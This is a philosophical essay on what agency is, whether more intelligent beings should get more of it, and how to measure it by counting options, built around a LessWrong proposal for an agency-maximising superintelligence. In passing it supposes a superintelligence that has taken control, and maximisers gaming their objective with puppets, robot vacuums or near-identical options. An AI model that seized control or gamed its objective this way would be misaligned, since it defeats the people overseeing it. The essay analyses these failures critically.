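# Defining agency, and whether more intelligent beings should have more of it

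## The proposal to maximise agency and the questions it leaves open

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of one's own goals. Philosophers have long counted it as part of a good life, and economists and computer scientists have tried to measure it. More recently, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have suggested that such systems could aim to increase human agency. Designers would instruct a powerful AI to protect and expand what people are able to do, and people would decide how to use those abilities. Anyone who wants to build such a system, or run a society on the same principle, must say what agency is, how much of it each being has, and how much each should get when some minds are far more capable than others.

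A short, informal version of the proposal raises all of these questions. On 14 February 2024 Michael Soareverix posted *Optimizing for Agency?* on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post starts from a belief common there, that an AI able to maximise a single objective would end up killing everyone, whether the objective was making paperclips or curing cancer. Agency looks like an exception because dead people have none, so an AI that maximised it would have a reason to keep people alive.

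Soareverix imagines a world in which a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task) has taken control. In general, the AI helps people do whatever they want, except reduce the agency of others. Every intelligent being, including animals, has a "domain" of agency that extends until it meets someone else's. Inside your own domain, you get what you ask for. If you want a burrito, a drone brings one. If you walk across a field and decide you want a house there, construction robots start building it. If another person wants the field to stay a field, your domains clash, and the AI sets up some kind of negotiation without manipulating either of you, because manipulation would itself reduce agency. The house might go up somewhere else, or it might go up on the field and the other person would get some land in return.

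That exception is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone loses an option either way. The person who loves the field can't keep it if the house is built, and the builder can't have a house on that spot if it isn't. Soareverix has both parties leave the negotiation with their agency still at its maximum. This can only mean that each has as much agency as is compatible with what the other has, which presupposes some view of how much the other ought to have. A lot also depends on what happens if the talks fail, which the example doesn't specify. If the field stays a field until both agree, its defender can hold out for a high price, but if anyone may build on open land, the builder can.

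Soareverix also suggests training the AI in a simulation where language models play humans, each with a set of options at every step. The AI would learn to enlarge those options without reducing anyone else's. If this worked, Soareverix expects that nobody could kill or harm another without full consent on both sides, and that conscious beings, even fish, would be more or less immortal. Everyone might end up in a simulation, where the AI has finer control, but they would be free to leave. Sleep and death both reduce agency, so a crude maximiser might forbid them, even though forbidding them also reduces agency. Addiction reduces agency too, so the AI might step in when it judges that a person has lost control, and the outcome would depend heavily on that judgement.

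Other researchers have developed related but more careful proposals. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) proposed that an AI should carry out its assigned tasks with a penalty for any action it expects to cause a loss of human agency. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants to help users reach a wide range of future states without having to guess what the users wanted. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a score for the long-term power of humans as a group, where power means the ability to pursue diverse goals. The score is averse to risk and inequality, so a gain to someone with little power counts for more than the same gain to someone with much. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), proves that a score with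 certain desirable properties must take particular mathematical forms. In what they describe as a cautious conclusion, they say that maximising such a score "softly" might be safer than having an AI maximise utility directly. Their score covers only human power, whereas Soareverix wanted to include every intelligent being, which introduces much of the difficulty.

### Being an agent and having scope to act

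Soareverix ends the post with a list of problems. The two most relevant here are the difficulty of defining agency and uncertainty about how it should scale with intelligence, especially if people want to become superintelligent themselves.

A commenter pressed the first of these questions, asking how anyone could specify agency precisely enough that the superintelligence really pursued it, and for the intended beings. The commenter pointed out that nobody has solved the problem of identifying the agents in a chunk of matter, and that an AI with a slightly wrong specification might fill the world with mere pictures of agency. The commenter placed some hope in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which offers a formal causal test and agrees that identifying agents is far from trivial. Soareverix replied that agency isn't the same as goodness but may be an easier target.

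LessWrong users are still arguing about how serious the problem of defining agency is. The post *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a slogan popular among researchers who study the mathematical foundations of agents, but argues against it, with about 65% confidence that "confused" is simply the wrong word. It compares agency to biological life, which comes in many forms that share some principles and may never fit one neat theory. Critics in the comments replied that biologists before Darwin could have said the same, and they were missing the central idea. Even if the post is right, I don't expect that to help an agency-maximiser much. An AI that hands out domains has to decide whether each borderline case gets one, whereas biologists can leave open whether a virus is alive.

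The word "agency" also has two meanings, and the commenter's objection applies to only one of them. LessWrong's *Agency*, the forum's reference page on the topic, notes that a being can lack agency for internal or external reasons. A rock has no goals and can't act, so it lacks agenthood, meaning that it isn't an agent at all. A child whose parents allow no freedom is an agent, with goals and the ability to act, but has a small scope of agency because little comes about by the child's own choices. From here on, "agency" without qualification means this scope, the quantity that someone might measure and share out.

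Definitions in the literature tend to emphasise either agenthood or scope. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group on the causal analysis of AI incentives, focus on agenthood. They interpret agency as goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction. The forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* focuses on scope, describing human agency as human control over the world. The paper itself also requires freedom from domination. A servant whose kind master never interferes may control a good deal but still lacks this freedom, because that control lasts only as long as the master stays kind.

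An AI that wrongly classed fish as objects would give them no domain, while one that recognised them as agents but mismeasured their scope would give them a domain of the wrong size. The post is unclear about who qualifies, since it refers in different places to intelligent beings, conscious beings and people. These groups may not be the same. A newborn baby is conscious but has hardly begun to pursue goals, while a future machine might pursue goals very competently and feel nothing.

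### Options, intelligence and moral status

An *option* is something an agent can bring about by choosing it. An *option set* is the collection of mutually exclusive options the agent can choose from. For example, someone with three job offers who can accept only one, or refuse them all, has an option set with four members.

*Intelligence* here means the ability to find and carry out effective means to a wide range of goals, whether or not those goals are good. *Enhancement* is any intervention, such as a drug, genetic change or computer implant, that raises a being's capacities above what they would otherwise have been. Enhancement is one way humans could become very unequal in intelligence. A superintelligence would create a larger gap, between humans and a machine.

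*Moral status* is how much, and in what way, a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a rock wrongs at most its owner. Moral status is separate from agency in both senses. For example, a person under general anaesthesia can't do anything but still counts as much as before.

### Whether agency grows with intelligence, and whether it should

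"How should agency scale with intelligence?" mixes a factual question, whether more intelligent beings have more agency, other things being equal, with an ethical one, whether anyone distributing agency should give more of it to more intelligent beings.

There is an obvious case that more intelligent beings do have more agency. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview about her book on agency, Hall defines agency as the capacity to see and act on all the degrees of freedom that life offers. Intelligence plausibly helps with the seeing. Two people may face the same locked door, and only one of them works out that the hinges are on their side. But acting also takes things like money, nerve, legal permission and a working body, so a brilliant prisoner may have less scope to act than a dull person who is free. Agency may also increase intelligence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working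 paper, argues that agency is core to how AI systems can become more intelligent, because they learn through action, as systems that play games, pilot vehicles and write programs have done. If so, a society that gave its most intelligent members more room to act might widen the intelligence gap that led it to do so.

None of this settles whether more intelligent beings should have more agency, since being able to get more of something doesn't by itself justify having it. Someone could believe that a superintelligence would have vastly more agency than any human and conclude that its makers ought to restrict it for that reason. It is also possible to believe that intelligence adds little to agency and still want to reward intelligent people with more of it.

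The picture of expanding domains can hide this gap between fact and ethics. Suppose two people start at opposite ends of a strip of land 100 kilometres long, and one is much cleverer and finds uses for land nine times as fast. If each domain grows until it meets the other, they meet 10 kilometres from the slower person's end, leaving the cleverer person with 90 kilometres. The rule for drawing the border produces this split without anyone having decided that intelligence deserves nine times as much. Soareverix says the AI would constantly balance agency between people, so presumably it would intervene in a case like this, but the post gives no rule for how it would do so.

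### What equal treatment could demand

A natural reply is that the AI should treat everyone equally. This could mean at least four things:

- Equal weight: a given gain in agency counts for the same, whoever receives it.
- Equal resources: everyone receives the same amount of land, money, machine time and so on.
- Equal agency: everyone ends up with the same scope to act.
- Equal liberties: the same rules permit and forbid the same things to everyone.

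Suppose 12 hours on a powerful computer are available to two people, Ann and Ben. Each hour would give Ann one project that she could carry out if she chose. Ben has had an enhancement, so each hour would give him three. The number of projects available to each person is a crude measure of their agency, but it is good enough for this example.

Equal resources means six hours each, which leaves Ann with 6 projects and Ben with 18. Equal agency means nine hours for Ann and three for Ben, which leaves each of them with 9 projects. Equal weight doesn't determine a division by itself, but if the aim is also to maximise total agency, Ben gets all 12 hours because he gets more from each hour. For equal liberties, suppose either of them may claim any unclaimed hour and Ben files claims three times as fast. He ends up with nine hours and she with three.

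| Demand | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Ann's projects | Ben's projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Equal agency | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Equal weight, largest total | 0 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Equal liberties, open claims | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 30 |

In every row, Ann and Ben are treated as equals in some respect, and Ann's share ranges from none of the hours to three quarters of them. Without the enhancement, Ben would also get one project from each hour and would file claims no faster than Ann. Giving them six hours each would then satisfy equal resources and equal agency, and the open-claims rule would produce the same split. It would also satisfy equal weight, since any division of the hours would yield 12 projects in total.

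## What makes something an agent

The example of Ann and Ben was based on the assumption that exactly two agents had a claim on the computer. It didn't address whether the computer was an agent too, or whether Ann and Ben together made up another one. An AI could get different answers to these questions depending on which definition of an agent it used.

Six cases show the differences. A thermostat turns on a heater when the room falls below 20°C. A bacterium swims away from a poison. A chess program picks moves. A language model with tools (a text-generating AI that can also browse the web, run code and send email) carries out errands. A company sells shoes. A person is asleep.

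### Acting for reasons

On the standard view in philosophy, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which means acting for reasons. In Donald Davidson's version from 1963, a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two together cause the action. For example, you walk to the kitchen because you want water and believe there is some there. A sneeze also has causes inside you, but you don't sneeze for a reason. The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. A waiter who wants to embarrass his boss may realise that dropping a tray would do it, and the thought may make his hands shake so much that the tray falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the tray intentionally.

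How many non-humans qualify as agents depends on what counts as a belief. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a test for belief that is meant not to assume a human mind. The system's information must be separable from its motives, so that the same information can be used for different goals. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects or properties, and it must change in response to new evidence. A thermostat fails because its temperature reading only works a switch, and a bacterium probably fails for a similar reason. A company may pass, since it can use the same customer records for a sales campaign and a lawsuit.

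The chess program is harder to classify. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some AI systems already act for reasons, because they learn which outcomes follow from which actions and use this knowledge to choose. A chess program that searches several moves ahead does something similar. Dung objects that this standard is too easy to meet. Parts of your brain may calculate the results of possible movements without your being aware of it, and those calculations aren't your reasons for anything. Dung proposes that a system with beliefs acts for reasons if it can also reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether a system could qualify in a simpler way. A language model with tools can write out the case for a plan and then change the plan, but what it writes may not describe what drives its behaviour.

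A sleeping person has beliefs and desires but isn't acting on them. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (updated July 2026), Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, use "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of acting, and a separate word for the process of acting. This is convenient because a sleeper still has that architecture and so remains an agent. MacDermott and colleagues instead use "agent" in a way that excludes someone who is completely paralysed, because that person has no way to choose an action. An AI that followed this usage too literally might treat sleeping people as non-agents and withdraw their domains.

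### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett shifted attention from what is inside a system to how an observer can best predict it. From the *physical stance*, you predict a system using the laws of physics and what you know of its make-up. From the *design stance*, you predict that it will do what it is designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this approach, something counts as an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting or explaining it.

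Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare two ways to describe a system. A *device* description gives a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* description gives a goal and supposes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the behaviour that the observer saw, and let G be the probability from the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking that device and agent are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

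probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows 4^24 rules, or about 280 trillion. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

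| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. The triangle that wandered on its way to the blue balloon was still classified as an agent, because a triangle following a rule that only reacts to nearby walls would rarely have reached the balloon.

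In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agent descriptions allowed only one goal, the agent score was 92.14 and the device score was 64.49. Lower scores indicate a better fit, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30. The same path was now overwhelming evidence of an agent, so the result depended on the observer's assumptions about agents.

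Deciding how much to penalise complicated descriptions is similarly difficult. If a device can be described by any computer program, that program can work out what an agent with a given goal would do, so a device can imitate any agent with a description that is longer by only a fixed amount. If the observer penalises devices for long computations but doesn't penalise agents for planning, nearly everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by doubling the length of the goal's description in the formula for its prior. This seems reasonable, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be.

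The thermostat is a borderline case, as Dennett thought, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. A chess program is a much clearer agent. Orseau and colleagues give the similar example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Even its policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead, is very hard to describe as a mechanism and very easy to describe as wanting to win. The language model on an errand and the company fit the agent description for the same reason. Bacteria reliably avoid harmful conditions, which is enough for Dung to ascribe goals to them in a minimal sense. The sleeper does not look like an agent, because a night of lying still and breathing is easy to predict without mentioning goals, but an observer who watched the same person for a week would conclude that they are one.

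Some who follow Dennett do not accept comparing predictions as the test for agency. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with reading it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) stresses that one system generally allows many such readings, and questions whether anyone could tell agents from non-agents, even in principle, by checking if their behaviour is optimal for some task. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that there is also little experimental evidence for the comparison of predictions, which Orseau and colleagues tried only in small grid worlds.

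### Adapting to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues make the more basic objection that Orseau's test depends only on what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its "behaviour" is ideal for stopping the water, but it would do the same thing if the pipe were wider. A company that charges the most profitable price would charge a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, if its actions came to have different effects.

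Suppose the thermostat's room is at 17°C and the heater warms it by one degree every ten minutes. The thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on below 20°C, so the room reaches 20°C in half an hour. Now suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler that lowers the temperature at the same rate. The thermostat switches the cooler on at 17°C, and an hour later the room is at 11°C with the cooler still running. The action now has the opposite effect but the policy hasn't changed, so the thermostat isn't an agent.

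The answer changes if the system includes the people who designed the thermostat. If they had known about the cooler, they would have reversed the switch. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt, so the combined system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get most of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They treat many game-playing AI systems the same way. The policy is frozen after training and won't adapt to new consequences, so in general only the training process is an agent.

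A similar experiment can show what an agent wants. Kenton and colleagues put an imaginary mouse in the middle of three squares, with a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse values the cheese for its own sake if it still responds to changes in where the cheese is, even when getting the cheese has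 no further effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation. Another is that the agents have separate goals. When a human and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the procedure fails and counts them as one agent. This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to protect people's agency, because the procedure would not distinguish a perfectly helpful AI from the person it was helping.

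The other cases depend on what counts as a change of policy. A chess program that consults a list of rules would play differently as soon as someone edited the list, but a frozen network that proposes moves from learned patterns would not. A language model's internal parameters are usually frozen during use, but if you tell it that a button marked "delete" now saves files, it may start pressing the button. You could call this a new policy, or the same policy responding to a new message. Most of the bacterium's responses would change only if its ancestors had evolved in a different world. When asked about ants on LessWrong, a member of Kenton's team suggested that ants inherit their agenthood from evolution in this way. He contrasted them with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again.

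| Case | Acting for reasons | Intentional stance | Adapting the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Borderline | Only with its designers |
| Bacterium | Probably not | Yes, minimally | Mostly only with its evolution |
| Chess program | Disputed | Yes | Yes if it consults the rules, no if frozen |
| Language model with tools | Open | Yes, during an errand | Depends on what counts as its policy |
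| Company | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Sleeping person | Yes, if dormant abilities count | Not from one night's behaviour | Yes, if someone can wake and inform them |

### Whether agenthood depends on a frame

All of these tests need somebody to pick out the system first. In the shoe company's case, the system could be the whole company, each of its several hundred employees, or just the sales department, with everyone else as its surroundings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* mentions this as an open problem. If every event in a universe has physical causes inside that universe, it is unclear what picks out one part of it as a candidate for agenthood.

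The causal definition doesn't answer this. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that someone must first divide the world into actions, policies and whatever the policies respond to, and doubted that there is an objectively right way to do this for things like a spinal reflex. Another critic, Roman Leventov, argued that if nobody can intervene on a policy separately from the behaviour it produces, the policy is just a product of the modeller's imagination. The co-author who replied said that observing the same situation many times gives a natural way to make the division, but agreed that no algorithm can list all the agents in an environment, "at least not yet". He thinks the work's main value is conceptual. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reprints the abstract of the journal version, says that the method discovers agents "given a set of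 variables and under certain assumptions".

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that no definition can avoid this kind of dependence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
2. There are usually several plausible places to draw the boundary. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
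3. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
4. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes.
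6. The choices in steps 2 to 5 make up a *frame*, and they are arbitrary. So whether something is an agent depends on an arbitrary choice of frame.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact list in step 1, since other definitions also need boundaries and goals. A simple case from MacDermott and colleagues makes the general idea hard to deny. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and lawn, but a larger model would include his ability to walk around the garden.

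The argument's weak point is the word "arbitrary". A verdict can depend on a choice even though some choices are much better than others. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, while saying that Mr Jones wants green grass lets us predict that he will fix the sprinkler, borrow a hose or pray for rain. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Dung, following Dennett's later work, holds that minimal goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which are visible from the intentional stance but exist independently of any interpreter. Some of the argument's claims are also only that two plausible frames disagree in some cases, which may well include thermostats but not people. I find this reply convincing but limited, because the argument still seems to show that a definition of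 agenthood is incomplete without a frame, though not that any frame will do.

However, how useful a frame is for prediction depends on who is predicting. Humans need to think about Mr Jones's goals because we can't calculate what his atoms will do. A superintelligence might be able to predict him much as we predict a falling stone. If it counted something as an agent only when the intentional stance improved its own predictions, people could stop being agents as it got smarter. A defender of Dennett can say that the superintelligence would be missing a real pattern, which is that Mr Jones would end up with green grass by many physically different routes. But then the definition has to refer to that pattern rather than to what helps a particular observer.

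### Profiles instead of a single scale

Some researchers have stopped looking for a sharp line. Dung describes each system by a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: there are states that it seeks out and maintains in many different situations. At a high level, it chooses by working out the value of possible outcomes.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without a prompt and, at a high level, relies on what it has learned more than on what its makers built in.
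- Efficacy: it affects the world directly, without someone else having to act for it.
- Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, in the sense already discussed.

A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent, and without that, other properties such as autonomy and efficacy don't count toward agency. A robot that moves entirely at random operates without help, but it isn't trying to do anything. An ordinary chatbot scores low on autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy, because it only produces text for a person to use. Giving it tools raises its efficacy, and letting it run by itself for days would presumably raise its autonomy.

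Dung allows one overall comparison. System A has higher agency than system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule leaves some surprising pairs unranked. Dung holds that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score high on every dimension except efficacy, which they lack. Bacteria do affect their surroundings directly, so a locked-in person doesn't have higher agency overall than a bacterium.

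To get a complete ranking you need weights, and the weights do most of the work. Suppose someone scores a bacterium and a language model with tools from 0 to 4 on each dimension, with these invented results:

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality | Equal weights | Autonomy and efficacy tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
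| Language model with tools | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

The same thing can happen whenever each system beats the other on some dimension, because either one wins if you put nearly all the weight on a dimension where it is ahead. Adding up scores also assumes that a step from 2 to 3 in efficacy is worth as much as the same step in planning, and the profile provides no basis for that assumption.

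Researchers haven't agreed on the dimensions either. Chai and Railton say in *Agency in Humans and AI* that definitions vary with their purposes, and that it might be best not to look for a canonical one. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They count as agents, with low levels of these capacities, both a sponge larva that can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. MacDermott and colleagues have eight dimensions, including self-preservation and four aspects of how well a system adapts. They think a human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat, but that AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than any human while having far fewer options.

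These lists go wrong partly because they mix agenthood with scope, which is how much an agent can bring about. Efficacy, influence and the number of available actions all concern scope. Researchers can try to measure scope separately, for instance with empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into the future. Taking efficacy out of the test for agenthood would remove the odd result about locked-in patients, who have lost scope but are as fully agents as anyone else.

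### What a maximiser would need

A definition of agency would need to be more robust for an AI that maximised agency than for a scientist, because the AI would look for the easiest way to satisfy it. If robot vacuum cleaners count as agents, the AI could fill the world with them. If behaviour alone determines what counts as an agent, it could use puppets. In the simulator that Orseau and colleagues built, the experimenter can make a triangle follow any path, so the triangle can score 99.9% as an agent even though nothing inside it pursues a goal.

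The causal definition is better protected against this sort of fake, because a puppet or a picture of a person doesn't adapt by itself when the consequences of its movements change. But the definition leaves the choice of variables to the modeller, and a maximiser that chose its own variables could choose ones that produced a lot of agents. It would also need to count agents correctly to give each one a domain. The co-author who replied on LessWrong expects that describing a system in less detail won't usually change whether it contains any agents, but can change how many there are. In one example in *Discovering Agents*, a learning system contains two agents when you look at its parts, and one when you look at it as a whole. The shoe company might likewise get one domain, or one for each employee, or both.

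The standard philosophical account handles the sleeper well and excludes the vacuum cleaner, but if it requires reflection on reasons, it probably also excludes newborn babies and fish. Dung's profile is more flexible because designers could require a minimum score on each dimension they cared about. They would have to choose those minimums on ethical grounds, and Dung doesn't think minimal goal-directedness is enough to make a being's interests matter morally. Heitzig and Potham's human-only score avoids most of the problem because an AI can identify humans without a general theory of agents. But it would need another rule for people who had changed themselves so much that it was unclear whether they were still human.

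## Measuring agency by counting options

Once a designer has decided which beings are agents, they must measure how much each one can bring about. The simplest measure, used in the example of Ann and Ben, is to count the projects open to each person. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proved that this measure follows from three assumptions that look hard to reject, even though counting itself looks too crude to defend.

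The two economists ranked option sets by freedom of choice, meaning how much choice a set offers, whichever option the person chooses. This measures scope of agency if the option set covers everything the person could bring about.

### Three assumptions that force counting

The assumptions, or axioms, are:

- No choice: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the bus has no more choice than someone who can only take the train.
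- Two beat one: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an option that they share.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The theorem is that only the cardinality rule satisfies all these conditions. Under this rule, one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more members. The proof takes four steps.

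1. Swapping one member changes nothing. Take a set that contains option a, and replace a with an option b from outside the set. By the no-choice axiom, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Now add the other members of the set to both sides, one at a time. By independence, the two sides stay equal. At the end, one side is the original set and the other is the set after the swap.
2. Sets of the same size are equal. If A and B have equally many members, then A has as many that B lacks as B has that A lacks. Swap these in pairs until A has turned into B. No swap changes the amount of freedom, so A and B offer the same amount.
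3. An extra option always adds freedom. Take any set, a member a and a new option x. Two beat one, so {a, x} offers more than {a}. Add the rest of the set to both sides, one option at a time. By independence, the side with x stays ahead.
4. Larger sets beat smaller ones. If A is larger than B, pick out as many members of A as B has. By step 2, they offer as much freedom as B. Put A's other members back one by one, and by step 3 freedom rises each time.

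For example, compare {bus, train} with {bicycle, taxi}. The bus alone equals the bicycle alone, so adding the train to both makes {bus, train} equal to {bicycle, train}. The train alone equals the taxi alone, so adding the bicycle to both makes {bicycle, train} equal to {bicycle, taxi}. By transitivity, the two original sets are equal.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested how much each axiom contributes by weakening them. Suppose a second option never reduces freedom but need not increase it. This lets in just one more ranking, on which all sets offer the same freedom. Now suppose also that adding the same option to two unequal sets can make them equal, though it can't reverse their order. Then you may stop counting at some ceiling. With a ceiling of three, a menu of 3 dishes and a menu of 300 offer the same freedom. All the surviving rankings are still counts of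 a sort, so Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the key one. If any lone option is as good as any other, you have nothing left to go on except the number. (Some economists doubt even that extra options never do harm, and Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, describe rules on which unfamiliar options count against a set.)

### Why the result is a warning

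Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and didn't offer their theorem as a defence of it. As van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they thought of it as a sort of impossibility theorem. If plausible axioms lead to such a naive rule, at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

Pattanaik and Xu's example starts with one person who can only take a train and another who can only take a blue car. These two people have equal freedom under the no-choice axiom. If both can then also take a red car, the independence axiom implies that they still have equal freedom. But the first person can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of the car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, because a red car adds much more to the first person's options than to the second's.

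An AI that maximised agency by counting options would have a strong incentive to offer many nearly identical ones. In Soareverix's training simulation, an AI scored on the number of options could offer someone a burrito with ten grains of salt, another with eleven, and so on, without ever building anyone a house.

Economists have tried to repair the rule in two main ways. Those who blame independence look at how different the options are, and those who blame the no-choice axiom look at how good they are. To compare the repairs, imagine a commuter who might have any of these option sets:

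- Two buses: a red bus or a blue bus.
- Bus and train: the red bus or a train.
- Train and taxi: the train or a taxi.
- Bus and hazards: the red bus, a walk along the motorway, or a wade through a sewer.

Under the cardinality rule, the set with the hazards comes first with three options, and the others tie with two.

### Options that are nearly the same

The simplest way to handle near-duplicates is to count kinds of option. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) proposed a rule of this sort in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, and Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) explain how it works in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*. You first judge whether each pair of options is similar. You then sort each set into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, and count the groups. The two buses make one group, the bus and train two, the train and taxi two, and the bus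 and hazards three.

Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose buses leave at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20, and two buses are similar if they leave within ten minutes of each other. The 8:00 and 8:20 are not similar, so dividing the three buses into groups of similar buses takes two groups. The 8:00 and 8:20 by themselves also need two groups, so the 8:10 adds no freedom under this rule.

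Van Hees's main objection is that the rule ignores how much options differ. A blue train and a red bus form two groups, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine. The second pair seems much more diverse, but the rule ranks the two pairs equally.

*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposes measuring freedom by the range that a set of options spans. If the law let you express only the most left-wing and the most right-wing opinions, legalising all the moderate opinions in between wouldn't widen the range, so by this measure it wouldn't give you any more freedom. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted this consequence, on the grounds that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions. But as van Hees points out, a country that bans only the far right would then have less freedom of speech than one that allows only the two extremes.

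It seems better to assign a distance to each pair of options and revise the independence axiom to account for it. The revised axiom has two parts. If two sets offer equal freedom, a new option adds more freedom to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after both sets gain a new option that is at least as far from it as from the other set. Van Hees proved that this axiom leads to a contradiction if the distance from an option to a set means the distance to the set's nearest member, even though the axiom seems to solve the problem with the red car.

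Holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks are enough to show this. Someone who can choose only the one-week holiday has as much freedom as someone who can choose only the four-week holiday.

- Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks from the first and one week from the second, so {1, 3} now beats {3, 4}. Then add the two-week holiday. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
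- Do it in the other order. The two-week holiday is further from four weeks than from one week, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Both orders produce the same two sets but opposite rankings of them. Van Hees found similar contradictions using the distance to the furthest member and a mixture of the nearest and the furthest.

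Adding up the distances to all the members avoids the contradiction but again gives near-duplicates too much weight. Suppose you can go away for one week or three. A two-week holiday is one week from each of these, for a total of two weeks. A holiday an hour short of one week is an hour from the first and two weeks and an hour from the second, for a total of two weeks and two hours. So the near-duplicate counts as adding slightly more freedom than the two-week holiday, which really is different.

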